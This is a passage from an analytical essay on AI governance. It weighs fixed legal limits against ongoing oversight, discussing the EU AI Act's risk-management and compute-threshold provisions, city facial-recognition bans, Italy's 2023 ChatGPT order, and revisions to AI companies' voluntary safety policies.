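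A reviewer who examines last month's rejections cannot prevent them, but can get the tool corrected for the next applicants. People can also set limits in advance. An employer might instruct the tool never to reject anyone who holds a particular licence, then check every few weeks whether the instruction works. Baum and Laux count this as corrective involvement only if the people responsible can revisit the constraint while the system is in use. Otherwise, the constraint is part of the design. A firm's internal limits can therefore be a form of ongoing control if somebody keeps reviewing them.

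### How a firm keeps checking its own system

Management-based regulation requires a firm to follow a cycle that quality managers call *plan-do-check-act*. The firm identifies its risks and decides how to address them, puts those measures in place, checks whether they work, corrects those that do not, and starts again. The law leaves most of these decisions to the firm, which knows the product better than a legislator does.

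The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of the AI Act, applies this idea to high-risk systems. It requires the provider to plan and run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk management system*, a guide for engineers, stresses that the provider cannot treat risk management as a single condition to meet before release. The provider must also document the process, which gives inspectors records to examine later.

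The vendor of the ranking tool would begin by listing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The tool might give women lower scores because of career breaks, or score the same CV differently on two attempts, as Privacy International found with real recruitment platforms. The vendor must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Some employers probably won't read the instructions, and some will probably reject everyone below a certain score without looking at the CVs.

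The vendor then chooses measures. It must eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible. For example, it could retrain the model so that career breaks no longer lower a score. Where appropriate, it must also add controls for risks it cannot eliminate. If scores remain unreliable for unusual careers, it could make the tool flag those applicants for a full reading. Finally, it must give employers information, such as an instruction not to use a cut-off score, and, where appropriate, training.

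Before release, the vendor must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds, then test the tool against them. For example, the vendor might require that two submissions of the same CV receive scores within two points of each other in 99% of trials. If this happens in only 94%, the vendor has to fix the tool and test it again. The threshold works like a fixed limit, but the vendor chooses the figure, and Article 9 requires only that it suit the tool's purpose.

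The risk that remains after all this must be "acceptable", and the provider initially makes that judgement. Because it wants to sell its tool, it has a reason to judge generously. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, if half the employers in a city bought the same tool, one bad score could shut an applicant out of much of the local job market. The provider could argue that no change to the tool's design would solve that problem.

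The cycle continues after the sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the vendor to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, from employers or other sources. Suppose the tool worked well for office jobs, but hospitals start using it to hire nurses, and their records show that it scores nurses who trained abroad far below equally qualified colleagues. The vendor has to evaluate this new risk, and may need to retrain the model, change the instructions and run the tests again. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring is especially important for systems that keep learning after release, since their behaviour can change without a new version.

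The vendor must base its monitoring on a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a uniform template, so vendors will be freer to design their own monitoring, but inspectors will find it harder to compare plans. Whether such duties reduce harm depends partly on who reads the plans.

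### What a regulator can demand

The European Commission's *Article 74* lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products on the EU market, get full access to a provider's documentation. They can also get the data that the provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. An official who suspects the ranking tool of bias could check whose CVs the vendor trained it on and whether the tests included nurses.

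Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, and an official may learn more from testing the tool with a few thousand CVs than from reading its code. But having to try other methods first could delay an investigation if the provider's records are incomplete or misleading.

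An outside body will usually not have checked the ranking tool before its release, because the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 74 lets authorities investigate but sets no timetable for routine inspections, so an authority may not examine the tool until someone complains or an employer reports a serious incident.

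The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office more detailed powers over the systems it supervises directly. If the company behind a leading chatbot sold a ranking tool based on the same model, the AI Office would normally supervise the tool, while a national authority would supervise a small vendor that licensed the model from another company.

The AI Office can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, who could use that access to evaluate the system's behaviour themselves instead of relying on the company's results. A company under investigation may offer commitments, such as testing its tool on nurses' CVs every quarter. The Office can make those commitments binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them.

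These requirements don't work without qualified inspectors. A recital in the European Union's Digital Omnibus says that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the recital does not provide the money, and the Office's funding still depends on the EU's budget.

### When the duties take effect

The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union says in the regulation that it did so mainly because of delays in preparing the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. It was therefore not ready to start requiring human control on the planned date, although the prohibitions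 in Article 5 had already applied for more than a year.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one copy of its ranking tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Employers that use the tool are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the regulation sets no such deadline for private employers.

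This exemption spares firms from rebuilding products designed under earlier rules. It could also discourage improvements, because redesigning an old tool to remove a bias may bring it under the full set of duties. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exemption, so an applicant rejected by an unchanged tool in 2028 can still invoke that article if the decision was solely automated.

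## Is AI too varied and fast-changing for fixed limits?

Coglianese and Crum think fixed limits should play only a supporting role in AI regulation, because AI does too many different things and changes too quickly for anyone to write the right limits in advance.

### The argument from variety and change

Because a rule applies one command to everything it covers, it works best when those things are alike, stay alike and fail for reasons people understand. Car brakes fit this description, and Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator could put an AI-assisted braking system through the same standard test as any other brake.

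Fixed limits are a poor fit for most AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife that can change the shape of its own blades. People use the same model to write emails, invent recipes and summarise medical notes. Developers also build models in different ways and train them on different data, and the resulting harms have little in common. For example, a tool that misreads a cancer scan and a chatbot that makes up a court case need different remedies.

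Developers usually know far more about their models than regulators do, and what users do with the models often surprises even the developers. Detailed rules written under these conditions will probably miss harms that nobody thought to list and block uses that would have done some good.

Change makes both mistakes more likely. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could set an accuracy test for that job. But if the restaurant then lets the model answer customers' questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill someone, and the accuracy test would not cover those answers.

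### What a ban on racial variables misses

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a strict ban on developers' use of racial variables. The ban can fail because a model can use zip codes as a proxy for race, as the hiring tool could. They add that a blunt rule can backfire if it prevents developers from finding and correcting discrimination. For example, the hiring tool's vendor might want to compare the scores of equally qualified black and white applicants, but it can't do this without knowing, or at least estimating, each applicant's race.

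The example is a good argument against this ban, but a weaker one against fixed limits in general. The ban restricts one input to the model, but the harm comes from the scores. A legislature can limit the scores instead, for instance by capping the gap between the average scores of equally qualified groups. A model that used zip codes as a substitute for race would then break the rule.

Coglianese and Crum think regulators can sometimes set and check such a cap for a tool with one narrow job, including one built on a general-purpose model. They doubt that regulators can do this for everything a general-purpose model might be asked to do. Even in hiring, people would argue over who counts as equally qualified.

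Some of the variety Coglianese and Crum describe matters less for banning a use than for regulating design. Article 5's ban on inferring workers' emotions applies whatever kind of neural network does the inferring, so legislators did not need to understand the networks. The variety of uses is a more serious problem, because a list of banned uses protects people only from what is on the list. Coglianese and Crum mention a repository of over 1,000 AI risks collected by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

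The fixed rules they accept for well-understood risks can be quite specific. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to give information about a crisis line when someone asks it for self-harm instructions. The developer would still have to run a risk-management system to keep looking for other dangers and for ways the required response fails.

### When a rule is worth writing

Some of this disagreement is about cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is an economic analysis of these two kinds of legal command. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. A standard tends to cost more each time someone uses it, because firms have to work out what it requires of them, and a court has to work it out again if there is a dispute.

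Suppose a rule on AI hiring tools costs $5 million to write and $2,000 to apply to each case. A standard costs only $500,000 to write, but $20,000 per case, because each one needs lawyers and expert witnesses. (The figures are invented.) For *n* cases, the totals are:

- rule: $5,000,000 + $2,000 × *n*
- standard: $500,000 + $20,000 × *n*

With 100 cases, the rule costs $5.2 million and the standard $2.5 million. With 1,000 cases, the rule costs $7 million and the standard $20.5 million. The two cost the same at 250 cases, and the rule is cheaper with any more than that.

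The faster technology changes, the fewer cases a rule can apply to before it becomes obsolete. A rule that lasts one year needs 250 cases in that year to do as well as a standard, while one that lasts five years needs only 50 cases a year. The required number is slightly higher if the standard outlasts the rule. A legislature that rewrote its rule every year for five years would need about 272 cases a year to do as well as it would with a single standard.

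Variety has a similar effect. If officials and firms deal with 1,000 cases a year and one $5 million rule suits them all, the rule pays for itself in three months. If the cases are split evenly among twenty uses of AI that each need their own $5 million rule, each rule covers only 50 cases a year and has to last five years to pay for itself.

Coglianese and Crum are therefore right that variety and speed weaken the case for rules, but neither is decisive, because the number of companies a rule covers also matters. Even a short-lived rule could save money if thousands of employers would otherwise each have to work out what a law on ranking tools requires. A rule about how to train the most advanced models would apply to only a few companies, so it would have to last much longer to be worthwhile.

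Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An employer can comply immediately with a rule against using zip codes, but an employer told to take reasonable care may guess wrong about what that means, or not bother to find out. Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule does not have to treat every case alike, because legislators can write different provisions for nurses, drivers and accountants, though they have to work out that detail when they draft the rule.

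Standards have an advantage when regulators know less than firms. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* explains that a regulator who does not know what compliance will cost each firm can wait until firms have taken their first steps, infer their costs from what they did, and then set more suitable requirements. But firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust, so standards are more attractive when adjustment is cheap. For example, an employer can change a cut-off score in minutes, whereas retraining a model can take months.

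The invented example leaves out the harm that a badly aimed rule fails to prevent, which may matter far more than legal costs. It also assumes that lawmakers replace a rule as soon as it becomes obsolete. The computing-power thresholds in some AI laws show what happens when an obsolete rule stays in place.

### Computing power as a legal threshold

A model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers run on specialised chips to train it. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach it in 29 days.

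A developer may cross the AI Act's fixed compute threshold, but doing so brings extra duties, most of which are forms of ongoing human control. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

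These duties took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (European Parliament). The 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk duties did not change this timetable (National Law Review). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

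California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The largest of them must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used the same threshold to require developers to report to the federal government.

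Legislators wanted to single out models with dangerous capabilities, which are hard to test for. Training compute was easier to measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that it was the most suitable measure then available as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, because it correlates with capability and risk and regulators can quantify it.

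Even this simple number needs interpretation. Under one of the AI Act's explanatory notes, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the count includes computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before its release, such as initial training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

### How newer models have strained the thresholds

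*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives training compute figures for four well-known models. DeepSeek and Meta reported the figures for their own models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The research group Epoch AI estimated the other two.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
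| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, California's threshold would have missed OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, while more and more ordinary models are exceeding the EU's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The number added each year is also forecast to grow, so the AI Office would have to spread its staff across more and more models, many of them well behind the most advanced.

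Some capable models stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the computation in the EU's threshold and a twentieth of GPT-5's estimated total. Developers can also save computation by reusing parts of an existing model or by *distilling* a large model (training a smaller one to imitate it). Every year, better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

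Computation after training poses a further difficulty. A developer can have a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt. This *inference* compute adds nothing to the training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that thresholds of the EU and Californian kind do not cover it. The three regimes he compared, in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, all attach duties to training and none to inference. He suggests that a capability which would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference.

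*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that models designed to reason step by step may escape the AI Act's threshold unless regulators interpret the words "used for its training" quite broadly. The extra training that teaches a model to reason may fall within the ordinary meaning of those words, since it is meant to improve the model before release. It is much harder to include the computation the model later uses to answer each user's question.

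The critics disagree about how much this matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a one-dimensional threshold departs from the technological neutrality of the rest of the AI Act. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but insufficient by themselves.

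### Proposals to revise the number

No single number for the EU's threshold can both exclude unremarkable models and catch small models that perform like large ones. Independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for a higher threshold in July 2025, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Some lobbyists proposed 10²⁶. That would spare the AI Office many unremarkable models, but it would also have excluded every model in the table, and it would still miss the small, capable ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those, but it would also add many harmless models.

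Other proposals would change how the EU maintains the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Heim, a co-author, had defended thresholds the year before. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. Under their scheme, developers would face a fixed limit at any given moment, while the people who set it would keep judging whether it should change.

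Regulators can also supplement the number with evidence of what a model can do. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it could have done so for a model like DeepSeek-V3. In comments that the law firm Pinsent Masons published in 2025, a speaker cited DeepSeek as a reason to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability to the threshold. Using such evidence makes the law harder to evade, but it requires the difficult testing that legislators had hoped to avoid by counting operations.

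The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and it planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to. The threshold dated from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. In September 2026, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

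This supports Coglianese and Crum's worry about speed, because even a one-number rule with a built-in procedure for changing it fell behind within three years. Bertuzzi describes a real conflict between adaptability and legal predictability, since a developer planning a long training run wants to know which duties will apply at the end. But an outdated threshold does limited damage when it is only used to select models for closer attention. The developer of an unremarkable model has to run some unnecessary evaluations, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. An outdated ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would have done much more damage.

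### Starting with principles and adding rules

Lawmakers can also start with broad principles and wait until they know more before they write limits into detailed rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for *frontier AI*, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A principle might require such systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test them for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and date quickly, while principles adapt better.

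Schuett and colleagues propose that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific over time, though not necessarily all at the same speed. They consider nine safety practices separately, including evaluating models, protecting model parameters from theft, and labeling AI-generated material, and accept that some requirements could be rules from the start.

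Kaplow's cost comparison helps explain why this order makes sense. Suppose officials begin with the $20,000-a-case standard for hiring tools, and what they learn from the first hundred cases cuts the cost of writing a good rule from $5 million to $2 million. They have already paid for the standard, so the rule would pay for itself after about 111 more cases. The early cases are expensive, but deciding them does some of the research the rule would have required anyway.

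Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind the proposal. They assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Finally, they assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for it. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the beginning.

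The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. An inspector with a checklist can tell whether a developer followed a prescribed protocol. But to judge whether the developer's own methods made a system "safe and secure", a regulator needs staff who understand those methods about as well as the developer does, and it needs them in the first years, before it has had time to recruit and train them. Coglianese and Crum's alternative also requires such staff. Their *Regulating Multifunctionality* concludes that regulators of general-purpose AI will need more resources and "top human talent" than regulators in other fields. If a government will not pay for such people, a crude rule that its existing inspectors can enforce may protect the public better than a principle they can't.

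## Why commit to a limit in advance, and do such limits hold?

A shortage of expert regulators is one reason to prefer a fixed limit, but supporters of red lines would want some limits even if every regulator had excellent staff. They think people make certain decisions better before anyone has a particular product to sell or crime to solve.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained the drawback of deciding early. For example, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule, meant to spare customers from barking and begging, also keeps out a placid guide dog that would bother nobody. A waiter who lets in every dog that looks quiet is no longer following the rule. Schauer calls a rule an *entrenched generalisation*. It is a generalisation because it is right about most cases, and it is entrenched because people apply it even to the cases it gets wrong.

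Any fixed limit on AI will produce some bad results, and lawmakers know this when they write one. They can still justify the limit if people deciding case by case would make more mistakes, or worse ones.

### Irreversible harm and later pressure

Ongoing human control depends on learning from mistakes. If the vendor of a hiring tool discovers in March that it scores nurses badly, it can retrain the model by May, and the rejected nurses can apply for other jobs. Nobody can correct an engineered pandemic in this way. Suppose that 200 people try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that its supervisors have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that they stop all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. (The figures are invented.)

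Lisa Thee works on red lines for the Global Council for Responsible AI. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), she argues for setting boundaries before AI has consequences "we cannot easily reverse". She describes a three-year-old who appeared in an image of sexual abuse. At the time, it could take about 30 days to get such information to the right police officer. Technology companies, charities and police together cut this to about 24 hours. The case shows that a late remedy does little good. But abuse images were already illegal, and it was a faster human response that helped.

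The same arithmetic applies to a ban. If 200 developers could build the dangerous model and each has a 1% chance of ignoring the ban, the chance that all of them obey is again 13%. The argument from irreversibility favours a ban only where breaking the ban is harder than fooling supervisors. It also favours limits on what a model can do over limits on how people use it, because authorities usually discover a forbidden use only after it has caused harm.

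Early limits may also protect decisions from pressure. A city council that debates police surveillance a week after a murder will mostly be thinking about the murder. A developer that has already announced a launch date has a strong reason to interpret its safety test results favorably. If either had set its limits a year earlier, it could have considered possible cases before facing one.

How well committing to a limit in advance works depends on how hard the limit is to undo. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), only new legislation can alter the EU's prohibitions in Article 5, while the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses through a delegated act, a simpler procedure. In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk duties but not the original prohibitions.

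This may only mean that the prohibitions cost companies little. When the Commission consulted the public in 2025, it received 547 responses, 150 of them from companies, and most respondents did not ask it to remove any prohibition.

A limit strong enough to withstand bad reasons for change will also block some justified changes, because later pressure to change it can reflect new information. If a city learns that facial recognition searches would have solved murders, for example, repealing its ban on them may be sensible.

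### Outside checks and individual rights

Under a complete ban on police face searches, an outsider who finds one search in a log has found a violation. Under a rule that allows "proportionate" searches, the outsider also needs the case file and enough expertise to judge the officer's reasons. The difference matters most to journalists and residents, who usually can't demand the file. Thee similarly argues that developers of autonomous AI should have to test their systems against defined limits and prove that the systems comply.

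Yet people can also see exactly what a precise limit leaves out. A police department barred from running facial recognition searches can ask the next town's police to run one, possibly without technically breaking the law. A standard is harder to sidestep this way, because a judge can ask whether the search was justified, whoever ran it.

Another argument for fixed limits is that officials should not weigh some rights against other goals case by case. The European Commission describes the practices in Article 5 as violating fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". Officials who weigh one case at a time often decide against privacy, because the benefit of a single search is obvious and the harm to each passer-by is tiny. A hundred officers might each be right that their own search was worthwhile, yet their searches together could create a city where nobody can attend a protest or visit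 a clinic unrecognised.

But rights can conflict, as they do when police want to search a station for a missing child, so even a ban based on rights involves a trade-off. The EU's lawmakers also rely on evidence when they decide how far such a ban should extend. Several respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools extended to migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect migrants. A supermarket cashier therefore has a protection that an asylum seeker lacks, although it is hard to see why the cashier's right is more fundamental.

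### City bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. Roughly 18 cities had banned police from using it by the end of 2020, and five more followed in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*.

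San Francisco's ban on facial recognition soon proved broader than intended. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) reports that the ban covered city employees' phones, because the phones could unlock by recognising their owners' faces. In December 2019 the city amended the law to let departments buy such devices if they were "critically necessary" and had no alternative. The ban also had a useful effect that few people could have predicted. Police staff hurried to disable a system for searching mugshots by face, which the public had not known about.

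Police then found ways around the bans. The Washington Post reviewed police documents and found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through their systems. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests after the ban, and none produced a match. That is a small number for a large police department, so the ban probably prevented many more searches than it shifted to other forces, though informal requests might not appear in the documents.

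Pittsburgh's facial recognition ban did not apply to software that other police departments produced or shared, so the city's police had little need for a workaround. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition" (The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021)).

A city can prevent some evasion by drafting its ban more carefully, as Minneapolis did. Its police may not use a partner agency's facial recognition system or ask the agency to search for them, with narrow exceptions. This mattered because county records showed that the city's police had used the sheriff's system 237 times in five years (Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*).

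The way it was drafted could not protect New Orleans's facial recognition ban from repeal. The city adopted the ban in December 2020, and the council reversed it in July 2022. During the debate, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* reported that critics thought the ban restricted the police too much. By then New Orleans had the highest murder rate in the country, and the council replaced the ban with a detailed policy that allowed the technology to be used (Rees, *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council*). The council repealed the ban under the kind of pressure that an early commitment is supposed to resist.

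Biometric Update counted no new city bans on facial recognition in 2022 or the first half of 2023. In February 2026, however, Milwaukee's police banned the technology "for now" after years of debate and a crowded public hearing (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). Because the department imposed the ban on itself, it can also lift it.

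### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order to stop ChatGPT from processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante also questioned whether OpenAI had a legal basis for using personal data and whether it checked users' ages (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*). OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023)).

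The service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). The company had also given users certain rights to opt out (DW). The Garante thus used a fixed limit to obtain changes in how OpenAI worked, and lifted the limit once OpenAI had made them.

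The order bound OpenAI, but Italians still looked for other ways to use ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found a significant rise in Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be abroad. Use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, also rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once ChatGPT was available again. An evasion rate can't be calculated from these figures, because people who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one to reach ChatGPT.

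Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured how the order affected programmers. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance that a user in Italy released software on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost time setting up workarounds.

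That result is weaker than it sounds. Releases are rare, so the fall was only from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of activity did not fall significantly, and users without a listed organisation showed no clear effect. Some programmers may also have switched to rival chatbots or GitHub's own coding assistant, which *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes remained available.

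The Garante's emergency limit worked within a day or two, but three years of ordinary enforcement against OpenAI left no penalty in place. The Garante fined the company €15 million in November 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland, where OpenAI had set up a subsidiary and where the regulator had become the lead authority for the company in February 2024. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final decision of its kind about generative AI in Europe.

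### The first months of enforcing Article 5

The Future of Privacy Forum found no enforcement action in the first year of the EU's prohibitions, largely because the rules for enforcing them, according to the European Commission's report, did not apply until 2 August 2026. For the eighteen months before that date, companies were legally bound by limits that the authorities could not yet enforce under the Act. In May 2026, governments were still choosing some of those authorities.

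Other laws covered part of the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators had already acted against some of the same practices under the GDPR.

Nobody knows how many companies broke the prohibitions in the meantime. The Commission looked at an OECD database that listed 3,791 AI incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The database draws mostly on news reports and gives only short summaries, so the Commission could not work out precisely how many incidents involved a prohibited practice. Most of the national governments it asked saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, partly because they had so little experience of applying it.

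Enforcement has now begun, shared between the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). In September 2026 Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Until August, the weakness of Article 5 was a lack of enforcement, and it is too early to judge what the inspectors will achieve.

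### Limits that AI developers set for themselves

AI companies have also promised to follow limits that no law required. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company would need stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

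Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) several times. Its public log lists the versions and the reasons for each change (Anthropic, 2026), and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyses the largest revision, which took effect in February 2026.

| Original or earlier commitment | What Anthropic did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Extended to six months in October 2024, after one round was three days late | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
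| Protect models from theft under ASL-3, with an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Widened the exception in May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Described as a minor revision |
| Apply ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Kept; active since May 2025 | Feasible at reasonable cost |
| Reach a higher security standard for more dangerous models | Recast in February 2026 as a recommendation for the whole industry | Makes sense only if other companies match it |
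| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 | Rivals would continue |

Anthropic made a small but awkwardly timed change to the insider exception, narrowing the security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

Anthropic (2026) gave vagueness as one of the main problems when it explained the February rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards where it was unsure. Its uncertainty did more damage to another purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade governments and competitors that it was time to act.

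Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured growth over regulation, and said that one company could not achieve some safeguards alone. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The new policy requires regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a published list of non-binding safety goals. A later version adds that the company remains free to pause if it thinks it should.

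People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite says that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong argues that the policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could easily have stated that its promise was conditional. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider such commitments from any AI company worthless.

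That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards and says the policy pushed it to. But either way, the pause commitment could not do what an early commitment is meant to do, because the company that made it could remove it, and did so before it had to pause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has changed in a similar direction. In its April 2025 revision, the company kept the principle that a model with highly dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release. It dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and said it would address that risk through other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a single competitor could now trigger a change in OpenAI's limits. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly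 and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

### What the limits that held had in common

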